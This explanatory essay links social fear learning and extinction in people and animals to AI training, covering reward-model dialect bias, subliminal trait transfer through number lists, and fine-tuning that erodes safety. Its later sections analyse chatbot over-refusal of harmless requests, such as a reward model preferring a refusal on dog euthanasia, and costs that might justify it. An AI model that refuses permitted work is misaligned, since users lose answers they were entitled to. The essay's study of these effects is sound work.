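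### A rule that nobody enforces

People avoid many things without ever having seen anyone punished for them. In *Mechanisms of social avoidance learning* (2015), Björn Lindström and Andreas Olsson proposed that this happens because people both copy each other and find it rewarding to escape a punishment they expected.

Relief can act as a reward because learning depends on the gap between what someone expects and what happens. In an invented example, suppose a person expects options A and B each to be worth −1 because either might bring a shock. They choose A and nothing happens. The outcome is 0, which is better than −1, so A's value rises. With a learning rate of 0.2, ten uneventful choices bring A to about −0.11, while B stays at −1 because the person hasn't tried it. A now looks much safer than B, although neither has ever done any harm.

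The researchers tested the idea in a simulation of 100 agents, which Lindström describes in his thesis. Each agent watched another agent choose between A and B 20 times, then made 20 choices of its own. Agents died at random, and newcomers with no knowledge replaced them. Neither option brought a reward. In one version, B carried a 0.5% risk of punishment each time, so an agent that chose B all 20 times would have only about a 10% chance of ever being punished:

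1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 0.095

A tradition of avoiding B could still form and outlive the agents that started it. Traditions also formed in a version without punishment, where the two options did not differ, so chance presumably decided which one the agents came to avoid.

The experiments with people followed the same plan. In most of them, participants wore electrodes and had already felt a shock that was uncomfortable but not painful. They were told they could avoid shocks by choosing correctly between two pictures. They first saw the choices of someone they believed was an earlier participant, but not the outcomes. In three of the four experiments, this demonstrator chose picture A every time. The group sizes in the table come from Lindström's thesis, and the rates from Karolinska Institutet's *Psychological explanation to how traditions are created* (2015).

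| What participants faced | Participants | Choices of picture A |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of shocks that never came | 25 | Over 95% |
| Promise of rewards that never came | 20 | 60% |
| Shocks at random, whatever they chose | 20 | Under 70% |
| Threat of shocks that never came, in a chain of people | 50 | 95% in the fifth generation |

(Both sources give a total of 120 participants, but the groups in the thesis add up to only 115.)

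Guessing would produce 50%, so people hoping for a reward (a better chance of winning cinema tickets) hardly copied. Olsson concludes that social learning influences people strongly when they need to avoid danger and less when they are pursuing a reward.

The comparison is imperfect because choosing A and having nothing happen meant opposite things to the two groups. It was a success for people who feared a shock but a failure for people who wanted a reward, who then had reason to try B. The gap between 95% and 60% may therefore come partly from what people learned after their first few choices rather than from a stronger urge to copy. Comparing only first choices would be a better test, because nobody had received feedback by then.

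The result with random shocks fits this reading. Picture A now sometimes led to a shock, so people had a reason to doubt the demonstrator, and they copied less.

In the chain experiment, ten people saw the demonstrator who always chose A. Ten more each saw the choices of someone in the first group, and so on for five generations. In the fifth generation, 95% of choices were still A. If people had copied each choice with 95% accuracy, errors would have built up and the share would have fallen to about 80%. Participants apparently ignored the occasional B and learned the general pattern, which their own uneventful choices then seemed to confirm.

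These participants lost nothing by avoiding B, so the experiments don't show how long people would follow a pointless rule that made them give something up. Lindström suggests that a ban on a harmless food could survive because people fear their neighbours' disapproval. Although they would be wrong to fear the food itself, they would be right to expect disapproval for eating it, rather like the toddlers who left a toy alone only while an angry adult was facing them. Someone who secretly tried the food would learn that it was harmless, but would still have a good reason not to eat it in public.

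Each person in the chain watched one other person, but a filmed reaction can reach far more people at once. MindBlog's *Social threat learning transfers to our decision making* (2019) quotes Lindström and colleagues as saying that footage of terror and disaster on social media has made indirect exposure to threats more common than ever.

### Why nobody finds out

An aversion prevents people from gathering the evidence that would correct it. The simulation that Lindström and colleagues used to study inherited biases shows how extreme this can become. Its agents expected every option to be worth 10 at first, and they had a learning rate of 0.3. When an agent saw another die after choosing an option, it recorded the outcome as −1000. A single observed death therefore changed the option's value to:

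10 + 0.3 × (−1000 − 10) = −293

If the other nine options are still worth 10, the simulation's choice rule gives the feared option a less than one in 10^130 chance of being chosen. The simulation contained only about five million choices (100 agents over 50,000 time steps), so an agent with this value would in effect never try the option again.

Experience could correct the aversion quite quickly if the agent ever got any. Suppose the option has become safe and now brings a reward of 12. One visit would raise its value from −293 to −201.5, and after 15 visits it would be back above 10. Watching another agent make those visits would work equally well, because the agents learned from others at the same rate as from their own experience. But if every agent in a group has seen the same death, none will be willing to make the first visit.

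Recording a death as −1000 matters more for the group than for the individual. If agents had recorded it as −20, the option's value would fall only to 1, and an agent would choose it about once in 73,000 choices. That is still almost never for one agent, but in a population that makes five million choices, somebody would try it occasionally and others could watch.

Newcomers can also end a mistaken aversion. An agent born without any knowledge assigns the feared option a starting value of 10 and is as likely to try it as any other option. Agents that inherit their parents' learned values start with a value of −293 for that option and avoid it because of a death they never saw.

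The opposite mistake doesn't last as long. An agent that wrongly thinks an option is safe will choose it, and half of its visits will be fatal. The agent may not survive to learn from this, but any observer will learn that the option is dangerous. A group that learns this way should therefore lose its false confidence faster than its false fears.

People are much less rigid than these agents. In the experiment by Selbing and colleagues, people who had seen a misleading film still picked the safer image about three times out of four. They made dozens of choices between only two options and kept trying both. The simulation better fits situations where one bad outcome seems unbearable and alternatives are plentiful.

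### When caution still pays

In the simulation, an observed death was always real evidence of danger, because only dangerous options could cause one. An aversion learned this way became mistaken only in a version where the dangers could move. In that version, they had a 0.1% chance of moving at each time step, or about once every 1,000 steps. Agents also had a 2% chance of dying from other causes at each step, so few lived longer than 100 or 200 steps. Most inherited warnings were therefore still correct, which helps explain why agents that also learned from their parents did so well in that version. Lindström and colleagues note that this advantage depends on the dangers changing slowly enough for the parents' lessons to be right on average.

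Whether to avoid something uncertain depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the chance that it is harmful, b the benefit of using it if it is safe, and c the cost of using it if it is harmful. Avoidance is better when:

p > b / (b + c)

A blackbird wastes a little time if it mobs a harmless bird, but it may die if it ignores a predator. If dying is 1,000 times as bad as wasting that time, the blackbird should mob anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. Mobbing could then be a good policy even if most of the birds it mobs are harmless.

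The same formula can give a different answer when the choice will come up again. Suppose that an agent in the simulation normally earns 12 points per step and expects to live another 50 steps, so its future is worth 600 points. A dangerous option kills half the time, which makes the expected cost of one try 300. If the option is safe, it brings 2 points more than the alternatives. For a single choice, the agent should avoid it when the risk exceeds:

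2 / (2 + 300) ≈ 0.7%

But if one try would settle the matter, a safe result would bring 2 extra points at each of the next 50 steps, or 100 in total:

100 / (100 + 300) = 25%

The rewards here are invented, and a single try rarely settles completely whether an option is safe. An agent that considers only the next choice will reasonably avoid an option with a 5% risk every time, even though it would do better over its lifetime by testing the option once.

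People seem to adjust their standard of evidence when they feel threatened. In *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, Globig, Witte and colleagues (2021) asked 91 people to work out whether they were in a good situation, with larger rewards than losses, or a bad one. Under threat, people needed less evidence to conclude that they were in the bad one. The researchers think this may be adaptive, which makes sense if danger has become more likely or more harmful, but it also means a frightened group will accept more false alarms.

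### Reward models and African American Language

A language model acquires a mistaken aversion the way the blackbirds did only if it copies someone else's judgement and nothing later shows that the judgement was wrong. Bias against a dialect is plausibly an aversion of this kind.

Many Black people in the United States and Canada speak African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. People who don't speak it often wrongly hear it as careless or rude. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 widely used reward models treat it worse than White Mainstream English, the paper's term for the variety that schools teach as standard.

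The study used 1,843 examples from a standard test of reward models, each with a request, a good answer and a worse one. A program rewrote the requests and answers in African American Language using 20 rules about grammar and sound. For instance, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The rewriting didn't change what the answers meant, so a fair reward model should still have preferred the good answer in each pair.

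All 17 reward models picked the good answer less often after the translation. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 models. In the iPhone example, one reward model had correctly favoured an answer that refused to reveal the PIN. After the translation, it favoured one that gave the PIN away.

When the same answer was written in both mainstream English and African American Language, every reward model tested scored the mainstream version higher, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. This was true even when the request was in African American Language. A policy trained on such scores would learn to answer in mainstream English however the user wrote.

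The translation program may partly explain these large gaps. Speakers of African American Language rated texts translated with the sound rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness. A reward model might score an answer lower because it sounds odd. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six reward models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no clear preference. But most of these texts were social media posts without any request, and reward models rarely have to score such texts.

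The drop in accuracy is therefore better evidence of a problem than the difference in scores. It is also easier to call a mistake, because nobody benefits when a reward model confuses a good answer with a bad one. The difference in scores is harder to judge because some users may prefer mainstream answers. Mire and colleagues cite research in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

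The reward models may have copied this aversion from people. Mire and colleagues cite earlier research showing that tweets in African American Language are more likely to be labeled "offensive". If raters react to the dialect the same way when they compare a chatbot's answers, a reward model will learn their prejudice, just as the blackbirds learned to mob honeyeaters. But Mire and colleagues also found very little African American Language in the data used to train reward models, so a model could do badly because it had seen too few examples, even if nobody disliked the dialect. It could also have inherited the bias from its base model, as some reward models did with their preference for "freedom" or "love".

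All 17 reward models had the same weakness, but raters may not have caused it. The models could have developed it separately because they learned from similar text, just as tits across Britain may have learned separately to open milk bottles. To find out whether raters caused it, researchers could train two reward models from the same base model on the same answers, one with ratings from people who speak the dialect and one with ratings from people who don't.

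The lack of corrective evidence is easier to establish. Suppose 1% of a developer's test examples are in African American Language. A 4-percentage-point drop in accuracy on those examples would lower overall accuracy by only 0.04 points, too little for anyone to notice. And once training has steered the policy away from the dialect, users no longer see answers in it, so they can't show that they would have liked them. Dialect bias thus persists in the same way as the blackbirds' mistaken aversion, and probably spreads in partly the same way.

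### Refusing the wrong requests

Mire and colleagues also had the reward models score answers to the question "Where can I euthanize my sick dog?" One model favoured an answer that offered sympathy and suggested talking to a vet when the answers were in mainstream English, but favoured "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" when they were in African American Language. The question was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the wording of the answers.

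This is only one example, and it shows which of two answers a reward model preferred, not what a finished chatbot would write. But a policy trained to score well on such judgements could learn *over-refusal*, refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

A model can learn to over-refuse even if nobody involved in its training had a mistaken aversion. Suppose the people who prepare safety data mark refusals as correct only when a request is dangerous, and many of the dangerous requests contain the word "kill". The model can fit the data by learning to recognise dangerous intentions or by learning to refuse requests that contain the word. Only the second rule would make it refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. If the data contain few harmless requests like this, both rules fit about equally well, and the model may learn either one.

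The first blackbird observer made a similar mistake. Its demonstrator was right to mob the owl, but the observer connected the reaction with the wrong thing. Later blackbirds then copied the mistaken aversion. A language model would do the same if developers trained it on an older model's answers, including refusals that no person would have approved. Each new model could then match its predecessor perfectly and still be wrong about which requests to refuse.

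Some over-refusal can be justified when a harmful answer does much more damage than a useful answer does good. Imagine 1,000 requests that contain an alarming word, five of which are dangerous. Refusing them all prevents five harmful answers and blocks 995 useful ones. This is worthwhile only if one harmful answer does at least 199 times as much damage as one useful answer does good. That could easily be true of requests about nerve gas. It isn't true of the request about the frozen program, because the rest of the sentence shows that the risk is practically zero.

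Excessive refusal also affects the developer and the user differently. A blackbird that mobs too much wastes its own time, but when a chatbot refuses too much, the user loses the answer while the developer avoids blame for a harmful one. A developer that considers only the effects on itself will therefore set the threshold for refusing too low, unless users complain or leave.

Users complain about refusals and rephrase their requests, which gives developers more corrective evidence than the blackbirds had. A harmless second version suggests that the first was harmless too. But this evidence is hard to interpret because people also dislike justified refusals, as Meta found with heart reactions. A company that refused less whenever users were annoyed would also start answering some dangerous requests.

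Over-refusal therefore develops partly the way mistaken aversions do in animals. It can start with a misread reaction, and when the model refuses, people never see an answer they could judge harmless. But most over-refusal comes from applying a justified aversion too broadly, and the people affected can report the mistake.

### Numbers that carry a love of wolves

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's preferences from data that seem unrelated to them. This effect, called *subliminal learning*, looks even more like social contagion. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* to find out when it works.

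The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as wolves, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers, which left 10,000 lists. They then trained a "student" model on the lists, without telling it about wolves, and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

The student, a small Qwen model, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training on the numbers. After training, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% when the researchers kept Qwen's default instructions throughout.

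The effect depended on details that should be irrelevant. One was the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Qwen's default prompt identifies it as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Nief and colleagues also tried a prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT, and no prompt. The table shows how often the student mentioned wolves, using the training setup that worked best for each prompt.

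| Prompt during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | **50.4%** | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 1.6% | **19.9%** | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | **97.9%** |

The preference was strongest when the test prompt matched the training prompt. One student mentioned wolves in nearly every answer when its prompt called it ChatGPT, but hardly ever when its prompt called it Qwen.

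The effect also depended on the training method. The student learned through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. A setting called the rank determines how much the add-on can learn. With Qwen's default prompt, the wolf rate was 1.0% at rank 2, rose to 50.4% at rank 32 and fell back to 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers trained the whole model instead, the effect disappeared.

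The researchers' explanation is that the teacher's preference for wolves slightly changes which numbers it produces. A medium-sized add-on can't learn each change separately, but it can reproduce many of them at once by making the student more like a model with that preference. A larger add-on can presumably learn the numbers directly, while a very small one can't learn much at all. Two tests support this explanation. Most of the effect remained when the researchers switched on the add-on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and nearly all of the effect disappeared when they switched it on everywhere except at that word.

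Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile artifact. Their evidence is good but comes from small models that anyone can download. They found the effect in Qwen and Google's Gemma 3 but not in Meta's Llama 3.1, and preferences for some animals, such as dolphins, didn't transfer at all. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies there.

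Subliminal learning has very little in common with the blackbirds' mistake. The student learns to imitate lists of numbers, and it picks up the teacher's preference as a side effect of how the add-on stores them. It never sees the teacher react to a wolf, so it has no reaction to misread, and the numbers contain no opinion for it to copy. The only similarity is that nothing in the training data could correct the preference, since none of the 10,000 lists mentions an animal.

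## How a learned aversion can be corrected

The usual way to weaken a mistaken aversion is extinction, which means encountering the cue repeatedly without harm. Therapists use it to treat phobias and call it exposure therapy. Someone afraid of dogs might start by looking at photographs of them, then sit in a room with a calm dog, and eventually stroke it.

This often helps, but the fear tends to come back.

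### Why fear returns

Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022) describe three circumstances in which an extinguished fear returns. In *renewal*, the fear returns when the person meets the cue in a different place from where the fear was extinguished. In *spontaneous recovery*, it returns after time passes. In *reinstatement*, it returns after the person encounters the original harm again, such as a shock in the laboratory.

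Fear can return after extinction, so most researchers think that extinction usually suppresses the original lesson by adding a second one. The second lesson is that the danger is absent in this particular place and at this particular time.

Rats show the same pattern. In *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, rats learned to fear a cue in one setting and then had four sessions of extinction in another. The researchers tested each rat in both settings and measured how much of the time it froze. The fear returned strongly in the original setting, even when it was old when extinction began.

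The Rescorla-Wagner rule can explain this if we include the surroundings. In its full form, the learner adds up its expectations for everything present, and the prediction error changes all of them. Suppose a rat fully expects a shock from a tone, so the tone's value is 1, and the extinction room starts at 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first tone without a shock changes both values by the same amount:

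0.2 × (0 − 1) = −0.2

The tone's value falls to 0.8 and the room's to −0.2, for a total of 0.6. The total keeps falling until it reaches 0, with the tone at 0.5 and the room at −0.5. The rat is now calm, but only because the room cancels out its remaining fear of the tone. In a different room with a value of 0, the total is 0.5, and the rat is afraid again.

Paskewitz and colleagues call the room a conditioned inhibitor, or safety signal. Once the total reaches 0, no error remains, so more sessions in the same room can't remove the rest of the fear.

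Reinstatement follows from the same arithmetic. One unexpected shock in the extinction room, without the tone, raises the room's value from −0.5 to −0.2. The values of the tone and the room now add up to 0.3, so the rat is somewhat afraid of the tone again, even though it has learned nothing new about it.

Some researchers have tried to change the original memory. Recalling a memory seems to make it briefly open to change before the brain stores it again, a process called reconsolidation. *Vicarious extinction learning during reconsolidation neutralizes fear memory* (2017) combined this idea with social learning by having people watch someone else's safe experience while the memory was supposed to be open to change.

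### Watching someone else stay safe

Armita Golkar and colleagues had introduced this social kind of extinction, called *vicarious extinction*, in 2013. In *Other People as Means to a Safe End*, they first taught 36 men to fear a picture of a face by giving them an uncomfortable shock six of the nine times it appeared. The men then watched a film in which the face appeared without any shocks. Some saw a version that included a person sitting calmly and looking at the face, while the others saw only the face, as in standard extinction.

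The men who saw the calm person responded less to the face afterwards. The researchers then gave everyone three shocks without warning, which normally brings the fear back. It didn't return in the men who had watched the calm person.

Seeing another person might have been reassuring in itself, so the researchers also tested whether it mattered what happened to the person in the film. The benefit depended on seeing that the demonstrator was safe, not just present.

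This is hard to explain with the simplest version of the learning rule. If the calm person were just another thing present during extinction, like the room, they would also become a safety signal. The tone, room and person in our example would each fall by 0.33, leaving the tone at 0.67. Without the person, the tone and the room would add up to 0.33, so fear should return more easily after social extinction. Golkar and colleagues found the opposite. Observers probably treat the demonstrator's calm as evidence about the cue, as the inference account suggests, though a calm face may also be pleasant enough to act as a small reward.

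The later paper *Social safety learning* compared people who learned about safety alone with several groups who learned it socially. Judging by skin responses, fear returned less in all the social groups, but only people who went through the safe experience together with someone else showed no return of fear. Watching blocked the return of fear in the 2013 experiment, but it may sometimes only reduce it.

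Strong fears are also harder to reduce. In an experiment with 54 people in *Vicarious Extinction Attenuates Reinstatement of High‐Intensity Fear* (2026), watching a film of someone else staying safe right after conditioning reduced a moderate fear and prevented its reinstatement, but did much less for an intense one. A second experiment, with 56 people, delayed the film. A one-day delay helped little, but after 14 days the film worked about as well on intense fear as it had on moderate fear. The comparison with immediate treatment reused results from the first experiment, so chance differences between the two samples could explain part of the improvement. But the 14-day group also did better than the one-day group on the feared cue itself.

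Reassuring information may be enough to reduce a learned fear in children. Skversky-Blocq and colleagues describe a study of seven- to nine-year-olds who had learned a fear from someone else's reactions. Hearing reassuring information reduced the fear as well as watching someone react calmly did.

### How many safe outcomes does it take?

In the simulation by Lindström and colleagues, seeing one death reduced an option's value from 10 to −293. An observer who only avoids the option will keep that value for life. But suppose the danger has gone and the observer watches others choose the option safely, earning 10 each time. With the simulation's learning rate of 0.3, each safe outcome removes 30% of the remaining gap, so after n of them the value is:

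10 − 303 × 0.7^n

The other nine options are still worth 10, so an observer with no aversion would choose this one 10% of the time.

| Safe outcomes observed | Value of the option | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −293 | Practically zero |
| 5 | −41 | Practically zero |
| 10 | 1.4 | About 1 in 47,000 |
| 17 | 9.3 | About 5% |

It takes seventeen safe outcomes to bring the value within one point of 10.

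This correction is slow, given how much each outcome reveals. A dangerous option in this simulation kills half the time, so every safe outcome doubles the odds that the option has become harmless. If the observer initially puts the chance of that at 5%, ten safe outcomes raise it to 98%. An observer using the learning rule still avoids the option almost completely at that point, because the recorded −1000 takes so long to average away.

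For rare dangers the rule has the opposite fault. If an option kills only 1% of the time, seventeen choices in a row will be safe about 84% of the time:

0.99^17 ≈ 0.84

The observer would end up with a value of 9.3 and very little reason to hold it. A long run of calm demonstrators is good evidence against a common harm but poor evidence against a rare one. This is a problem for any attempt to prevent fears by showing people that others aren't afraid.

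### Preventing a fear before it starts

Mineka and Cook tried this with monkeys in 1986. One group of laboratory-reared monkeys first watched another monkey behave calmly around snakes. A second group spent the same time near snakes with no other monkey to watch, and a third watched a calm monkey with neutral objects. All three groups then watched monkeys panic at snakes.

Most of the monkeys that had seen another monkey stay calm around snakes developed little or no fear of them. The other two groups became afraid, so neither familiarity with snakes nor the company of a calm monkey could explain the protection, which Mineka and Cook called immunization.

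Askew, Reynolds and colleagues (2015), in *Inhibition of Vicariously Learned Fear in Children Using Positive Modeling*, tested whether something similar works in children. The children learned about three Australian animals that were new to them, the quoll, the quokka and the cuscus. One animal appeared ten times with scared faces, another ten times with happy faces and the third ten times alone. The researchers asked the children how afraid they were of each animal and had them place a Lego figure on a board representing a nature reserve to show how far from each animal they would like to be.

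In the first experiment, 56 children aged seven to nine read one of three leaflets before the fear learning. One explained almost exactly what had happened to the blackbirds, through the story of a child who becomes afraid of a lizard after seeing a man afraid of it. It said that people can pass on such a fear forever even if the thing they fear isn't dangerous. Another leaflet gave harmless facts about the three animals, and the third, a control, was about Greek gods. Neither the story nor the animal facts stopped the children from learning the fear.

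In the second experiment, children first either saw positive reactions to the animal or simply became familiar with the sight of it. Both reduced the fear they learned later. Askew and colleagues conclude that prevention works best when it takes the same route as the fear, so a fear learned by watching is best prevented visually. They may be right, but they tested leaflets and pictures in separate experiments, and with only 17 to 20 children per leaflet they could have missed a modest benefit from the leaflets. The familiarity result also differs from the result in monkeys, which got no protection from just being exposed to snakes.

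Adults can also be immunized against learning a fear from others. *The Transmission of Fear Between Individuals Can Be Counteracted* (Neuroscience News, 2016) reports three experiments in which people who first saw a demonstrator safe with a cue didn't learn to fear it from a later film. The protection applied when the same demonstrator appeared both times, and adding more calm demonstrators didn't strengthen it. It would be reassuring if protection were generally limited to the same demonstrator, because a calm neighbour then wouldn't stop anyone from heeding a stranger's alarm.

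Immunization is reliable only when the demonstrator has good reason to be calm. A laboratory-reared monkey is calm around snakes because it has never learned anything about them. Another monkey that copied its calm and then ignored a wild-reared monkey's panic would be safe around a rubber snake but in danger around a cobra. The observer behaves the same way whether immunization has blocked a mistaken fear or a useful warning, so the experiments can't show which of the two happened.

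Direct experience may limit the damage. In the breathlessness experiment by Albert and colleagues, people who had watched a calm demonstrator still learned firsthand to fear the dangerous shape, though the film had let them see which shape it was. With something like a cobra, however, the first direct experience could be fatal.

### When someone else's alarm revives an old fear

Social learning can also undo a correction. Haaker, Diaz-Mataix and colleagues (2021), in *Observation of others’ threat reactions recovers memories previously shaped by firsthand experiences*, taught people to fear a cue through direct experience and then extinguished the fear. When these people later saw somebody else react to a threat, their bodies responded to the old cue again. Rats also returned to defensive behaviour after watching another rat's reactions.

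People's responses rose only in the context where they had seen there was danger. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Fear reactions of others recover our own memories of danger* (2021), the revival of fear was also stronger in surroundings that resembled those where the person had first learned it.

In our rat example, one real shock raised the room's value from −0.5 to −0.2 and brought back some fear of the tone. The results of Haaker and colleagues suggest that another individual's alarm can have the same effect as the shock, as the shock account predicts. The inference account can also explain these results. If someone is getting hurt in the room, the period of safety may be over, so it makes sense to be wary of whatever was dangerous there before.

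Either way, a group can keep its members' old fears alive. Someone who has lost a fear of dogs may regain some of it after seeing a neighbour flinch, even at something other than a dog. The blackbirds would face this problem all the time, because a bird that had learned to ignore honeyeaters would still see its neighbours mob them.

### Teaching a language model to refuse less

The closest thing to extinction in a chatbot is training it to answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *FalseReject*, a set of about 16,000 such requests with answers that reason about the context, and trained several language models on it. The models refused fewer harmless requests, and the researchers found no loss of safety overall.

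A safety score that stays the same on average doesn't guarantee that every warranted refusal has survived. Take the 1,000 requests with an alarming word again, five of them dangerous. Suppose a model refuses 99% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the rest, and that training makes it less inclined to refuse anything, dividing the odds of every refusal by 20. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Before | After |
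|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 99% | 83% |
| Harmless requests refused | 30% | 2% |
| Harmful answers per 1,000 requests | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Useful answers blocked per 1,000 requests | 299 | 21 |

The training unblocks 278 useful answers but also leads to roughly 0.8 harmful ones. This is worthwhile unless one harmful answer does more than about 350 times as much damage as one useful answer does good.

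Developers can partly avoid this problem by pairing each harmless request with a dangerous one that uses the same words. The model then has to learn the difference, much as people in the fear experiments learned to tell the yellow square from the blue one. If the training data contained only harmless requests, the model could fit it perfectly by becoming reluctant to refuse any request.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI changed what its models learn to avoid. Earlier training centred on whether the request looked dangerous, but GPT-5 was trained on whether the answer is safe. The model can respond to an ambiguous chemistry question by explaining the principle and leaving out the recipe. OpenAI reports that this made the model more helpful and safer on requests that could serve either good or bad purposes. Counting warranted refusals is a poor way to measure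 this method's downside, because some of them become partial answers, and the downside depends on how much harm those answers could do.

### Adding the outcome

A more direct remedy is to collect the data on actual harm that training on reactions so often lacks. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues had evaluators judge a chatbot's advice after seeing its likely consequences. In one setting, the chatbot advised shoppers. A shopper who is told that a product has the right features will be pleased at first, but less so after buying it and finding that it doesn't. Training on these later judgements produced advice that served users better than training on immediate ones did, even though a language model had only simulated the consequences.

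This experiment corrected misplaced approval. Using the same method on misplaced refusals would be harder, because nobody sees what the refused answer would have led to. A developer could ask experts to estimate it, but the new label would be another judgement that may reflect the same aversion as the old one. The experiment also didn't measure warranted refusals, so it is unknown whether the method would reduce those too.

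### Which model to correct first

Developers who find a mistaken aversion can retrain the policy, the reward model or both. The order matters if they plan to do more reinforcement learning afterward.

Suppose a reward model scores a refusal to explain how to kill a frozen program 2 points higher than an explanation. With β at 2, a full round of training multiplies the odds of refusal by e^4, or about 55. Developers then retrain the policy on harmless examples until it refuses only 2% of the time. If they run another round from this repaired policy with the old reward model, the odds of refusal rise from 1:49 to about 55:49. The policy then refuses 53% of the time, which undoes the repair. With a corrected reward model that scores the two responses equally, refusals would stay at 2%.

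So correcting the reward model first makes sense, but it isn't sufficient. In Kongsilp's shopping experiment, the improved judge mostly avoided the old mistake, but the retrained models still lost most of their gains, apparently because the judge gave them too few clear reactions to learn from. Correcting a reward model with users' complaints would also eliminate some warranted refusals, since people dislike those too.

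### Does the old behaviour come back?

Further training can change what a model refuses. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that models became more willing to answer harmful requests after training on ordinary, harmless data. The models lost warranted aversions, which is the opposite of relapsing into over-refusal, but the result shows that later training may undo a balance reached earlier.

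There is also evidence that training can hide information in a language model without removing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger used methods meant to make models forget certain facts. They then retrained the models on some of those facts and tested them on others that couldn't be guessed from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. This looks much like reinstatement, where one reminder brings back more than it teaches. But the models were relearning facts, and they may store an inclination to refuse quite differently.

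Renewal may also have a counterpart in AI. The student model that favoured wolves under one system prompt hardly mentioned them under another, so what a model learns can be specific to the setting where it was trained. A developer who corrects over-refusal under the company's standard prompt should check that the model doesn't still over-refuse under a customer's prompt.

Published work on over-refusal seems to have no equivalent of the three unannounced shocks. To test for a similar effect, researchers would take a model trained out of refusing harmless requests, give it a few new examples of warranted refusals, and see whether it started refusing to discuss frozen programs again. They would also need to give the same examples to a similar model that had never over-refused. If only the first model relapsed, the old aversion had probably survived the corrective training. Without that comparison,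 we can only guess whether over-refusal returns the way fear does in people.

Unlike therapists, developers can go back to a copy of the model saved before the problem began, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This removes everything the model has learned since, including any warranted refusals. It works only if the aversion arose after the copy was saved, so it would not correct a dialect prejudice already present in the base model.

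## Should AI be taught values through human reactions?

Developers can correct some mistaken aversions, but the work is slow and they may never find the rest. That might seem reason enough not to teach AI through human reactions, except that children appear to learn a great deal this way. The case in favour has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Children acquire many of their values by watching how other people behave and react.
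2. Those reactions carry information about what people value that nobody has written down.
3. Machines can learn from the same signals.
4. So machines can acquire values by learning from reactions.

### Do the premises hold?

The claim about children has good support. Andrew Meltzoff, who studied emotional eavesdropping in toddlers, told the University of Washington that the values children learn are more "caught" than "taught". *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* similarly argues that approval has worked as a reward and disapproval as a punishment since early in human history, and that this helps whole societies pass on norms.

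But that paper counts any regularity in behaviour as a norm, and a child can copy a regularity without learning the value behind it. The toddlers who left a toy alone only while an angry adult was facing them had learned when to hold back but not why they should. Children also learn by asking questions, hearing explanations and getting hurt, so the premise doesn't show that watching alone would be enough.

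People's reactions carry information that isn't written down, such as which jokes a widow will mind at her husband's funeral. But much of what people value is written down, and language models are trained on a great deal of it. A model hardly needs to see people's reactions to learn that they dislike being lied to. Reactions add the most when the question is about one person or occasion, but then there are also the fewest other observations to check them against.

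Machines can learn something from these signals, since models have learned to predict hearts, pulses and facial expressions. But a model could predict a frown without minding it, whereas a child usually does both. Even if machines can acquire values from reactions, whether they should depends on how good those values turn out to be and on the alternatives.

### Learning generosity from a cooking game

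In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a system could learn how altruistic a group is by watching its members play a video game. They recruited 190 white and 110 Latino adults in the United States, and expected the Latino participants to share more because earlier research had described Latinos as more collectivist.

Each participant ran a kitchen and had 60 seconds to deliver as much onion soup as possible. In the next kitchen, a chef secretly controlled by a computer had much further to walk for onions and kept calling for help. The participant could leave an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but this left less time to make their own soup.

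In the first round, Latino participants shared about one onion for every four soups they delivered, and white participants about one for every seven. The difference was statistically clear, but the standard deviation within each group was at least about twice the gap between the groups. A person's group is therefore a poor predictor of how generous that person will be.

The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning. They cut the recordings into 2,958 short episodes, each running from the moment a player picked up an onion to the moment they put it down. In 476 of these, the player shared the onion. For each group, the method worked as follows:

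1. Start with a guess at the reward function, a small neural network that scores a situation from 18 numbers, such as the chef's position and whether there is an onion on the shared counter.
2. Train a simulated chef to earn as much of that reward as possible.
3. Compare how often the simulated chef and the real players were in each situation.
4. Raise the reward for situations the players were in more often, lower it for those the simulated chef was in more often, and repeat.

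If the players left an onion on the counter in 16% of episodes and the simulated chef did so in only 5% (an invented figure), the method would raise the reward for an onion on the counter. Like the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the method learns by reducing an error, but here the error is the difference between the simulated chef's behavior and the players'.

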